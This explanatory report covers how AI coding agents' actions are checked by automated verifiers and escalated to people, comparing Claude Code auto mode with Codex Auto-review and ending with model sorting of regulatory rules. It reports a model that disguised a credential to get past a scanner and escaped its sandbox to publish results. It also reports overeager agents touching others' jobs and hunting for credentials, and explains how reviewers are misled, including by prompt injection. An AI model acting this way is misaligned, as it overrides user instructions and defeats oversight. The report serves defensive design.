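# When an AI agent's decision should pass from an automated verifier to a human arbiter

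## Agents, verifiers, arbiters and the disputes between them

An AI agent is a system, usually with a language model at its centre, that uses tools to act on someone's behalf, for example by running commands, editing files, sending messages or making payments. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Agents act faster than anyone can approve each step, and much of their appeal is that they don't need such approval. Many products therefore place an automated checker, called a verifier, between the agent and its tools. The verifier may be ordinary code, a second model or both, and it can allow a proposed action, block it or escalate it. Escalating means passing the decision to a higher layer and holding the action until that layer answers or a stated default applies. The higher layer is the arbiter, who decides cases that the verifier does not settle or that somebody contests.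 Another model can fill that role, but "arbiter" alone means a person.

Shi and DiFranzo argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) that when the user stops watching, the work of checking moves into the software around the agent, which sets permissions, keeps records and can interrupt the work. This raises the questions of when a case should pass from the verifier to a person, how the choice should reach that person, and who checks the verifier.

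### One request and its three outcomes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the verifier in the company's coding agent, gives an example of these layers at work. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project that programmers keep on their own computers and on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them.

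Suppose the pattern matches fourteen branches. Twelve hold work that the team has already merged into the main version. The other two hold unfinished work by a colleague who is on leave.

If the verifier allows the command, the agent deletes the branches in about a second without asking anyone a question. This is the best possible result if the user wanted a tidy server and their colleague had given up on those two branches. Otherwise, the colleague may be the first person to notice the error, a week later.

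If the verifier blocks the command, the agent receives a refusal, but the task need not end. The agent could delete only the branches on the user's machine, or print the list and ask. Anthropic's reasons for a block here are that the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. If the user did want the server's branches deleted, the block is a mistake that takes a retry or one more sentence of instruction to fix.

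*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as an interruption that suspends the agent, registers a pending decision with a higher authority and resumes the agent only when that authority responds. Escalation therefore requires extra software to hold the pending case, notify the arbiter and restart the work once the arbiter answers. It also needs a rule for what happens if the arbiter doesn't answer. For a command to delete old branches, the sensible default is to let it lapse, because leaving the branches on a server over a weekend does no harm, whereas approval by default would delete them even if the arbiter never read the notification.

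According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an escalation needs a named owner to end in an accountable verdict, and the owner must have the power to stop, revise or narrow the action. An arbiter with that power could limit the deletion to the twelve merged branches. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists deletions, payments, permission changes, external messages and deployments among the actions that need fresh approval from the owner. Choosing the arbiter is harder on a shared server, where the owner and the user can be different people. Only the user knows what "clean up" meant, but two of the branches are the colleague's, so the user's approval would confirm what the request meant without establishing that the user had the right to make it.

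The outcome of a case depends on how the verifier sorts it. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a common arrangement they call the Approval Gate. The verifier first applies rules that forbid actions, which override all others, then rules that permit them, and it sends anything that matches neither to a person. The designer writes the rules according to whether someone can undo an action and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. In the branch case, the verifier would block the deletion without asking anyone if the team had forbidden all deletions on the server, but would refer it to a person every time if the team had written no rule about it. Some products have a model review the unmatched cases first, so a person sees only some of them.

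### Four kinds of dispute

A dispute is a disagreement over whether an agent may take an action or whether it did a task properly. The branch case can produce four kinds of dispute, which differ in who can raise them and who can end them.

The most frequent dispute is between the agent and the verifier, as when the agent proposes a deletion and the verifier refuses it. The agent can then propose something narrower or, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes, ask the user for the go-ahead, but it cannot overrule the verifier. According to the product's documentation, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, if the user has said "don't push", the verifier treats the instruction as a reason to block until the user lifts it, even if the agent judges that some condition has been met. The user can end the dispute by retrying the blocked action with a manual approval,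 unless an explicit deny rule covers the action. Such a rule blocks in every mode, so whoever wants the action must change the rule first.

Two verifiers can also disagree. A coded rule may flag every deletion on the server, while a model that reads the conversation treats "clean up" as permission to delete. The software that combines their verdicts raises this dispute automatically, and the user may never hear of it. An order of precedence written beforehand can settle it. For example, Anthropic's documentation of hooks, which are scripts that run at set points in the agent's work, says that a script can deny a command, but if it returns no decision, the command still has to pass the other checks.

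Precedence ends the disagreement without establishing which verifier was right. When the two disagree about a fact, evidence can show which is right. In *VeriHarness* (2026), a method for verifying long tasks, a resolver locates the disputed claim and looks for the check with the largest expected information gain, the one whose result should, on average, most reduce uncertainty about the answer. Suppose the verifiers disagree about whether the team has merged all fourteen branches, and the odds are even, which amounts to one bit of uncertainty. Reading the branch names would barely shift the odds. Asking the server for commits (saved changes) missing from the main version would settle the question and gain the whole bit. The resolver estimates these gains by judgement rather than calculating them. It discards any answer that the evidence contradicts, and leaves the claim open if the evidence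 settles nothing. A disagreement over what the user meant by "clean up" has to go to the user, because no query to the server can resolve it.

The principal may dispute what the agent did, as when the user finds fourteen branches missing from the server and objects that the request covered only the laptop. The principal can resolve part of this dispute alone, by stopping the agent or correcting the instruction. Someone else, normally the organisation that runs or supplies the agent, has to settle who should remedy the loss. Shi and DiFranzo set out what that organisation should have ready: an identifier for the action, a reviewer, the evidence it has kept and the remedies on offer. A log can serve as evidence, but a log alone gives the user no way to appeal. The agent's own summary should carry little weight, because it comes from the system that made the mistake.

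The last kind of dispute is between parties with no authority over each other. The colleague who lost two branches never gave the agent an instruction and may have no access to its records, yet has the strongest complaint of anyone. Shi and DiFranzo argue that people in this position need their own route to a review. A manager can settle such a dispute within one company, but companies in dispute with each other have no shared manager. If a contractor's agent did the clean-up and claims its fee, and the client's agent refuses to pay, each side may have a verifier that supports it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that agreements for high-value commitments name arbitrators, standards of evidence and a cancellation period in advance, so that a party can contest or unwind a deal. It concedes that this remedy works only at human speed, and agents can conclude many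 more deals while the arbitrator reads about the first.

### Review before an action and review after it

A reviewer, human or automated, can check an agent's action before or after it happens. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes both arrangements. In one, the agent pauses for confirmation before each potentially consequential action. In the other, the agent acts first and the reviewer then inspects the result. In a third arrangement, common in practice, the agent runs freely until a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence, halts it.

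Reviewing an action afterwards lets the work continue without delay, but it is enough only if the reviewer can still put things right. That depends on whether the action is reversible. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, determined by what the tool does and how hard the effect is to reverse in practice. It does not depend on who authorised the action. The deleted branches would be just as hard to recover if a director had approved the deletion.

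Whether a deleted branch can be recovered depends on the details. In Git, the version-control program, a branch is a name that points to the latest in a chain of commits. Deleting the branch removes only the pointer, as a reply in the GitHub forum thread *How do you restoreBranches that You Deleted from the /branches screen* explains, and the commits stay in the repository, at least for a time. Git's documentation lists force-deleting a branch as a common way to lose commits and shows how to get them back. On a programmer's own machine, Git keeps a log of where each branch used to point. According to *Update docs for logAllRefUpdates*, a change to the documentation of JGit, the Java implementation of Git, that log is off by default in a "bare" repository, the kind without working files that shared servers usually hold. GitHub's *Deleting and restoring branches in a pull request* explains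 how to restore a branch whose pull request, a formal proposal to merge it, has closed. The colleague's two branches were unfinished, and if they never had a pull request, that method does not apply. Recovery may then depend on whether someone's laptop still has the commits.

So Anthropic's word "irreversible" is too strong for many servers. A verifier can still reasonably assume that the deletion is irreversible, because it has access only to the command and the conversation, not to the colleague's laptop. Wrongly assuming that someone can undo the deletion does far more harm than wrongly assuming that nobody can.

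Shi and DiFranzo argue that, as a general rule, the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review it should have before it runs. They also want designers to judge "undo" by consequences, since restoring a file does not retract a release that people have already downloaded. Even a repository with excellent records may not make an action's consequences reversible. Code review at merge is early enough if the merge is the step that matters, but too late if the agent has already changed a shared branch or exposed a password. By the same reasoning, edits to files inside a project can usually wait for later review. Anthropic lets its agent make them without a check by the model that reviews riskier actions, because version control keeps the earlier text.

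Whether an action can be reversed depends partly on how the system is designed. If the agent first copied all fourteen branches to an archive it could not delete, the clean-up could go ahead and a person could safely review it on Monday. Where no such step exists, the review has to come before the action, and somebody has to wait for it.

### Misses and false alarms

A reviewer, whether a person or software, can be wrong in two ways. A miss, or false negative, is a harmful or unauthorised action that the reviewer allows. A false alarm, or false positive, is an acceptable action that the reviewer blocks or flags. The miss rate is usually calculated as a share of harmful or unauthorised actions, and the false-alarm rate as a share of acceptable ones.

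Lowering one rate tends to raise the other. In an example with invented counts, a verifier gives every action a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and blocks or escalates any action that scores above a cut-off. Of 1,000 actions, 20 are harmful and 980 are acceptable. The first count in each cell of the table is for a cut-off of 70, and the second is for a stricter cut-off of 40.

| | Verifier stops the action | Verifier allows the action |
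|---|---|---|
| **Harmful (20)** | 12 → 18 | 8 → 2 (misses) |
| **Acceptable (980)** | 10 → 98 (false alarms) | 970 → 882 |

The stricter setting cuts the miss rate from 40% to 10% but raises the false-alarm rate from about 1% to 10%, because the scores of harmful and acceptable actions overlap. A deletion the user wanted and a deletion that destroys a colleague's work can look identical in the conversation and so get the same score. Moving the cut-off changes which of the two errors the verifier makes. Better evidence can reduce both. For example, a verifier with information on which branches held unmerged work would score the two deletions differently.

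Rates also don't show the workload. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises operators to convert them into an expected number of human cases. In the example, the verifier stops 22 actions at the looser setting, 12 of them harmful, and 116 at the stricter one, 18 of them harmful. If every stopped action goes to a person, that person will mostly be approving harmless requests at the stricter setting and may scrutinize them less, an effect known as approval fatigue. If the tired arbiter approves half of the 18 harmful actions, eleven harmful actions run, including the two the verifier missed. At the looser setting, if an alert arbiter catches all 12, only the eight that the verifier missed run.

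## Automated reviewers in coding agents and when they stop for a person

The coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, originally gave users two main options, approving risky actions one at a time or switching the checks off. Approving each action interrupted the work, and Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of the prompts anyway. With the checks off, nothing stopped the agent from damaging the user's files. Both companies have since added a mode in which a second model makes most of these decisions, called auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex. Nearly all the figures for both modes come from the companies' tests of their own products.

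### The order of checks in Claude Code

In auto mode, each action the agent proposes goes through a series of checks in a fixed order, and the first one that applies decides the outcome. Written rules come first. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule prompts the user, and an allow rule lets the action run. No allow rule can approve a command to delete the whole disk or the user's home folder.

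Some allow rules are so broad that they would let the agent run any code, such as a rule that approves every command beginning with "python". Claude Code suspends these rules while auto mode is on, because otherwise the second model would never receive the commands most able to do damage. According to Anthropic, about 48% of active users of the terminal version had written such a broad rule by June 2026. Narrower rules, such as permission to run a project's tests, stay in force, so the commands they approve still skip review. Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that a narrow rule can still approve a command with a destructive argument that the rule's author did not foresee. An optional setting addresses this by sending almost every shell command for review, which makes the agent wait more often.

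If no written rule applies, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project folder. Everything else goes to the second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project folder, and the launch of subagents, which do part of the main agent's work.

The classifier works from a written prompt, which in March contained more than twenty rules about what to block, a short list of exceptions and a description of the systems the user trusts. The prompt includes an instruction to judge an action by what it would do, regardless of how the command looks. If the agent writes a script to a file and runs it, the classifier assesses the script. It treats a chain of commands as one action.

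Under its prompt, the classifier must also check whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the task. It treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier would block this because the job might have belonged to someone else. In another incident, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for this kind of overeager behaviour and for honest mistakes, but it also blocks such actions if an attacker has hijacked the agent or the agent is pursuing a goal of its own.

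The classifier reviews an action in up to two stages. The fast stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it clears the action, the action runs; otherwise, the reasoning stage reads the same material again, works through the case step by step and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the fast stage, so only a few need the reasoning stage, which is slower and uses more compute.

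### What the classifier reads

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the exact commands and requests the agent proposes. By November 2026 it also read the project's file of standing instructions. Anthropic removes the agent's prose and tool results from its input.

The system withholds the agent's prose from the classifier because an agent can argue for its own actions. It might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that a server definitely belonged to the project, and the classifier might believe it. The system also withholds tool results because web pages and files can contain instructions planted by an attacker (prompt injection), and the classifier can't follow instructions it never sees. Even without seeing them, the classifier can often catch the resulting action. If a planted instruction leads the agent to send passwords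 to an unknown address, for example, the classifier can block the transfer because the user never asked for it.

The agent itself still reads the pages, so a separate program scans tool results before they reach it and adds a warning when the content looks like an attempt to take control of the agent. An attacker has to get past the scan, steer the agent, and then get the resulting action past a classifier that has not read the attacker's text.

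This design leaves the classifier without facts that the agent has. In the branch case, it would not receive the list of fourteen branches that the server returned, so it could not detect that two of them held unfinished work. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and gives a similar example. If the user never mentioned a job called "abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a query or invented it.

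Anthropic also tested adding the agent's prose and the tool results to the classifier's input, but the classifier then performed worse on real overeager actions. Anthropic tentatively suggests that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to frame the decision. When the classifier was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions of any arrangement, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for, because it had no record of the request.

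Since March, Anthropic has given the classifier some of the facts it was missing, while still withholding the agent's account of them. Claude Code now checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it and passes the result to the classifier, according to Anthropic's documentation. It also checks whether an upload's destination is public or private. These facts come from the software around the agent, so the agent can't embellish them.

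### The March 2026 tests

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, used to measure false alarms. The second was 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 invented attempts to send data out of the company, many disguised.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 invented data leaks |
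|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast stage alone** | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| **Both stages** | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage receives only the actions that the fast stage has flagged, so it can turn a block into a permission but never the reverse. Adding it was therefore bound to reduce false alarms and increase misses. It cleared about 95% of the false alarms but also released about 11% of the overeager actions that the fast stage had correctly flagged.

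If nearly all of the 10,000 calls were acceptable and every block stopped the work for a person, the fast stage alone would have interrupted people needlessly about 850 times, or once every 12 calls, which would invite approval fatigue. With both stages, the number would fall to about 40, or once every 250 calls.

The miss rate is much less certain than the false-alarm rate. The classifier allowed about nine of the 52 actions, or 17%, and with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that somebody noticed, so it leaves out any kinds of overeager behaviour that employees didn't notice. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since the March version, which ran on Sonnet 4.6. By November the default model was Sonnet 5 and the rules were longer, so the 17% rate may not apply to the current version.

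Anthropic judged auto mode's 17% miss rate against what the user did before. It saw auto mode as a large improvement for someone who had switched off all the checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who read every prompt carefully. The company advised against using it in place of careful human review on important infrastructure. Anthropic has since argued, from a study of 1,053 paid testers, that few users review prompts that carefully.

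In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in the March results, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly accepted something the user had said as consent. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent proposed a force-push, which overwrites the history of a branch on the server. The classifier identified the force-push as dangerous but treated the user's request as permission for it. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that single approval as covering later actions too.

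A longer list of dangerous commands would not fix this, since the classifier already classified the commands as dangerous. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Ordinary requests are vague, so a classifier that required explicit permission for every step would block much of the work that users want done.

Anthropic's November 2026 documentation sets a strict standard for consent. To clear a block, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough, but naming the branch as well can be. The approval covers one action unless the user says it is a standing one. The user therefore has to know which detail matters. It is also unclear how often the classifier applies the standard correctly, since its typical error in March was to find consent that the user had not given.

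### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action in auto mode, it normally sends the refusal and a reason back to the agent without involving a person. The agent is instructed to look for a safer way to do the task and not to work around the refusal. If blocks went to a person instead, even 40 false alarms in 10,000 calls would be a nuisance on a long task left to run overnight.

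Claude Code's auto mode pauses after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, and the user gets ordinary permission prompts again. If the user approves the prompted action, auto mode resumes. Users cannot change either limit.

The limits matter because each retry gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. If an agent tried three variations of a harmful action and the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one would get through is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. Real attempts resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower, but unlimited retries would still weaken the protection.

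False alarms can reach these limits because they come in clusters. A classifier that doesn't recognise a company's own server, for example, will block every attempt to use it. If false alarms occurred at random, at a rate of 0.4%, a session would need about 5,000 reviewed calls to accumulate 20 of them. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, so the person who receives the prompt may be dealing with a settings problem rather than a dangerous agent.

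Counting blocks does not account for severity, so the user is brought in after three blocked downloads of a harmless file but not after one blocked attempt to delete a production database. The count also leaves out actions that the classifier wrongly allowed.

If no user is present, there is nobody to prompt. In March, Claude Code ended such a run once the blocks reached a limit. By November 2026, it instead skipped the blocked action and continued with the rest of the task, unless the developer had connected a tool to answer permission requests. An unattended job can now continue after a few false alarms, but it no longer has the limit, which Anthropic had described as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user wouldn't want.

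If the classifier returns no decision, for instance because a request times out, Claude Code refuses the action.

### Auto mode as the default

Anthropic launched auto mode as an optional research preview for customers on one business plan, and recommended using it in isolated environments (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By November it was the default on every plan for people using a recent version of Claude Code in a terminal or in VS Code, a code editor.

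Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, checked this against the company's documentation on 12 November and listed the exceptions. Unattended runs start in manual mode, and in these runs Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for something to approve it. Sessions also start in manual mode if the organisation uses the settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, or if an administrator has turned auto mode off. A user can also choose a different default.

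In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the same three plans. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Many users never change the default, so a model is now the first reviewer in most new Claude Code sessions.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex runs in a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses it can reach. In its usual configuration, it can read files, edit those in the project folder and run local commands without asking. It has to request approval to go further. With Auto-review, a second Codex agent decides on these requests instead of the user, and the sandbox's limits stay the same.

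The reviewer therefore receives only actions that cross the boundary. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation lists commands that need wider permissions, blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders, calls to outside tools that require approval, and visits to new websites in the browser. Codex's requests to operate other applications on the user's computer still go to the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them without review. The automated reviewer received the other 720, approved 713 and refused seven. After four of those refusals the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. Automated review therefore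 reduced interruptions by a factor of 240 in this sample, and the paper gives a general figure of roughly 200.

Almost all of that reduction comes from the 713 approvals, so its value depends on whether those approvals were right. OpenAI measured the published 99.1% approval rate on requests that users had already approved, so it shows how often the reviewer agreed with users, not whether the approvals were right. If users had approved some requests without reading them, the reviewer's agreement would still count as a success.

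The tests on dangerous actions are more useful for this purpose, though they rely largely on synthetic cases. OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions. It missed 0.7% of actions caused by prompt injection when the test covered running an attacker's code, exposing secrets and uploading data. When Trębacz and colleagues added destructive deletions and data tampering, the miss rate rose to 9.8%, although they considered most of the additional misses too minor to block. The 9.7% rate does not show that OpenAI's reviewer is better than Anthropic's, which missed 17%, because OpenAI invented its overeager cases and Anthropic collected its own from real sessions.

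OpenAI also made the opposite choice about evidence. Its reviewer reads the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, although it rarely does. In the branch case, this reviewer could read the list of fourteen branches and check on the server which ones the team had merged. It would also see anything the agent wrote to defend the deletion and any instructions an attacker had planted in the tool results. OpenAI's own testers were able to mislead the reviewer into approving commands in some cases, and in a test that Anthropic commissioned, some planted instructions succeeded against Codex with Auto-review on.

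Anthropic found that the extra material made its classifier worse, but a result from one company's model and a small set of cases doesn't establish that every reviewer would do better with less. A sensible compromise is to withhold the agent's arguments but let the reviewer collect facts for itself. Both products have moved some way towards letting the reviewer collect facts.

A refusal in Codex works much as it does in Claude Code. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a materially safer approach or ask the user, and it finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. According to OpenAI, Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews, within the same turn (the work that follows one user message). The limit of ten in 50 catches an agent that mixes refused requests with acceptable ones, which would reset a count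 of consecutive refusals. It also counts only recent refusals, whereas refusals can accumulate over a whole session towards Anthropic's limit of 20.

As of September 2026, OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permissions, advises people to begin most tasks in the mode that asks the user for approval, rather than in Auto-review. Desktop app users have to enable Auto-review in the settings before they can select it.

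### Who has the last word

In Codex, a user who disagrees with a refusal can open a list of recent refusals and approve a single action. The approval covers one retry of that exact action. The reviewer then checks the retry, with the user's approval as part of the evidence, and can refuse again if the policy doesn't allow users to override that type of refusal.

This arrangement is unusual because the person appears to be the higher authority, yet the automated reviewer decides after the person has approved the action. The second review offers some protection against a tired or hurried user approving a refused action without understanding it. It is frustrating for a user who does understand the action and has good grounds for wanting it. That user can take the final decision away from the reviewer by switching to the mode in which people approve requests themselves, which OpenAI says is always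 available.

In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier can lift what Anthropic calls a soft block if the user specifically describes the action, but it never lifts a hard block, whatever the user says in the conversation. By default, the hard blocks cover sending data outside the user's trusted systems. A user who still wants a hard-blocked action has to leave auto mode and approve it at a prompt, or run the command personally.

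Deny rules are firmer still. They block in every mode, and an employee can't remove one that the organisation sets through its central settings. A developer can override an organisation's soft block by adding a personal exception, so a company that wants to forbid all deletions on its server should use a deny rule instead.

Soldani points out that a mod, an add-on that runs inside Claude Code, can approve even an action that a deny rule refuses if the machine has no central settings and the user has an individual account. This matters more for people who install software from strangers than for companies, but on such a machine, a mod that the user has forgotten about can make the final decision.

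In both products, the user can usually bypass the reviewer by changing modes, and the organisation can set limits that the user can't change. Neither product gives anyone else a say. Neither would prompt the colleague whose two branches are at risk, and both might allow the deletion if the user specifically approved it.

### Acceptable steps and unacceptable sequences

Each reviewer reads part of the earlier record, but rules only on whether the next proposed action should run. An agent that works for hours can therefore reach a bad result through steps that would each pass review.

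OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how an internal model trained to work alone for long periods got around its restrictions. In one case, the model tried to obtain private solutions submitted by other systems instead of solving the problem it was given. An automated scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected a login credential, and the model then disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it. In another case, the model was told to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to publish them on GitHub. Earlier models had given up in that situation.

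OpenAI concluded that checking individual actions was no longer enough to show what a long series of them was working towards. The credential case also exposes a weakness in Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's prose from its classifier. The model said, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the scanner. A reviewer that read only commands would have had to infer this. Anthropic accepts the general point and regards monitoring an agent's reasoning as a complement to its classifier, since each can catch problems the other misses.

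Codex's reviewer also never receives actions that stay inside the sandbox, so an agent could prepare something harmful there and submit only a final request that looks innocent. Trębacz and colleagues say people should not rely on Auto-review to stop a model that is deliberately hiding its intentions.

Anthropic does review some sequences of actions, namely those taken by subagents. The classifier checks the task before the main agent hands it over, because the subagent will treat its instructions as though they came from the user. It then checks each of the subagent's actions and reviews the full history when the subagent finishes. If this final review finds a problem, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a warning attached. The subagent's actions have already run by then, so the review can only stop the main agent from relying on the work.

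After the incidents, OpenAI suspended internal access to its long-running model and built a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of actions as it works. If the model appears to be evading a restriction, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can examine the record and let the model continue if the alarm was false. Unlike a trigger that counts refusals, the monitor can stop a session in which no reviewer has refused anything.

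To test the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It published no rates, and the reruns did not always reproduce the original behaviour. One of these misses was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, which did no damage only because it timed out before it ran.

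## Which questions an automated verifier can settle

Anthropic and OpenAI designed their own coding agents and decided in advance which checks to leave to code and which to give to a model. An agent that handles loans or investment advice must also obey rules that regulators wrote for people, and nobody has worked out which of those rules code can check.

### Decidable rules and judgement

A rule is decidable if a fixed procedure can settle it from recorded facts without interpretation. "Logs are kept for 24 months" is decidable because a few lines of code can compare the dates. "The disclosure is adequate" is not, because somebody has to decide what the reader needed to know. Decidability has little to do with difficulty, since checking ten thousand logs by hand would be tedious and an inadequate disclosure may be obvious at a glance.

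Lawyers make a similar distinction between rules and standards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explains that a rule's content is settled before people act, while an adjudicator settles a standard's content afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did. Rules usually take more effort to write, but standards take more effort to apply, both for the adjudicator and for people deciding how to act. A verifier may apply the same requirement thousands of times a day, so turning a standard into a rule can quickly save more effort than it takes. But a fixed rule will forbid some harmless acts and permit some harmful ones that its author didn't foresee.

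Many requirements combine a question that code can settle with one that needs judgement. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the deadline by comparing two timestamps, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. If the firm gave the whole rule to code, the code might pass every disclosure that mentioned a conflict, and the firm would certify compliance without anyone having assessed materiality. If it gave the whole rule to a model judge (a language model that assesses actions against written criteria), it would pay for a model to compare two dates. It would be more sensible to split the rule and send only the question of materiality to a judge.

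Even the deadline requires some choices before code can check it, such as which event starts the clock. In an experiment Robohub covered in 2013, Greg Conti, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of a speed limit, using the same record of one car's commute. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability*, some programs issued no tickets and others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. The programmers had to decide for themselves whether a stretch of speeding was one offence or many. Once someone has made that choice, code applies it consistently, even if it is wrong.

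Adding a lawyer to the team may not prevent such mistakes. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, gave an extract from US bankruptcy law to 15 small teams, six of which included a law student. Most of their tools gave incorrect legal advice and made the law look stricter than it is, even where a legal expert had taken part, and the teams didn't notice the errors.

Code can enforce much of the policy for an agent with a narrow job. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined policies for customer-service agents, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. They judged that code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements on the agents' behaviour (74%). Simple measures, such as checking that the person cancelling a ticket owns it, were enough for 88 of those. These were favourable cases, however. Only seven of the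 80 safety benchmarks the team reviewed stated checkable rules, and a model wrote the medical assistant's policy. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents, including coding agents, had checkable rules that applied across tasks.

### Asking models to sort the rules

A team can sort fifty rules by hand, but a regulated firm may have thousands, each with several conditions, so it may want a model to decide which conditions need a judge. Rhodes tested whether models can do this.

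Of the 832 conditions in the test, 231 came from regulatory text (175 from the EU AI Act and 56 from guidance by FINRA, which regulates US brokers). Another 73 came from the rules of a deployed credit agent, and 328 were synthetic, with known answers. The remaining 200 were clear cases, either instructions that code can obviously check or open-ended questions about the quality of an answer. Four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B) labelled every condition as decidable or as needing judgement, with no option to hedge.

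Rhodes measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two labellers agree on a share *p* of the cases and would agree on a share *c* by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Every pair of models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on the clear cases and between 0.20 and 0.50 on the regulatory text.

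The lowest agreement score was between GPT-4o and Llama. Of the 231 regulatory conditions, GPT-4o called 41 decidable and Llama called 145 decidable, with 39 in common. The two models therefore gave the same label to 123 conditions, or 53.2%. Given how often each model used each label, they would have agreed on 41.8% by chance, so kappa is (0.532 − 0.418) / (1 − 0.418), or about 0.20. The disagreement was far from random, since Llama applied a much looser standard, accepting nearly everything GPT-4o accepted and 106 more conditions.

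Rhodes calls it over-claiming when a model labels a judgement condition as decidable, and under-claiming when it does the reverse. The table gives the rates of both errors, some calculated from Rhodes's precision and coverage figures.

| | Over-claiming, regulatory text | Under-claiming, regulatory text | Over-claiming, credit agent's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| **Claude Opus** | 6% | 54% | 29% |
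| **Claude Sonnet** | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| **Llama-3.1** | 37% | 24% | 46% |

Over-claiming, in which a verifier treats a judgement condition as decidable, is more dangerous than under-claiming. Code returns a pass or a fail that looks like any other result, and the case never reaches a judge or a person. An escalation policy can't catch the mistake, because it covers only cases the verifier has recognised as needing judgement. Under-claiming wastes money on model calls, but somebody can notice that on a bill. The chance of at least one error, of either kind, rises with the number of conditions in a rule. If a model had an independent 90% chance of sorting each condition correctly, it would sort all the conditions of a five-part rule correctly only 59% of the time.

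GPT-4o was the most cautious model on regulatory text and the least cautious on the credit agent's rules, so a firm could not have picked a safe model by testing it on regulations. Rhodes explains this by saying that an agent's rules look mechanical. They mention fields with names like "customer_consent_logged", which suggest that code only needs to look up a value, when the real question is whether the customer consented.

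More detailed instructions didn't solve the problem. When Rhodes gave the models a step-by-step procedure with worked examples, they agreed more often on regulatory text. But on the 71 conditions where they newly agreed, the shared answer was right only 58% of the time, while always answering "decidable" would have scored 75%. On the credit agent's rules, the share of disputed conditions stayed at 33%.

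GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, so current models may sort better. Rhodes also tested one model trained to reason before answering, and it had the worst result, over-claiming on 92% of the credit agent's judgement conditions. But that model had only 14 billion parameters, so its result is weak evidence about the strongest systems.

### When the models agree

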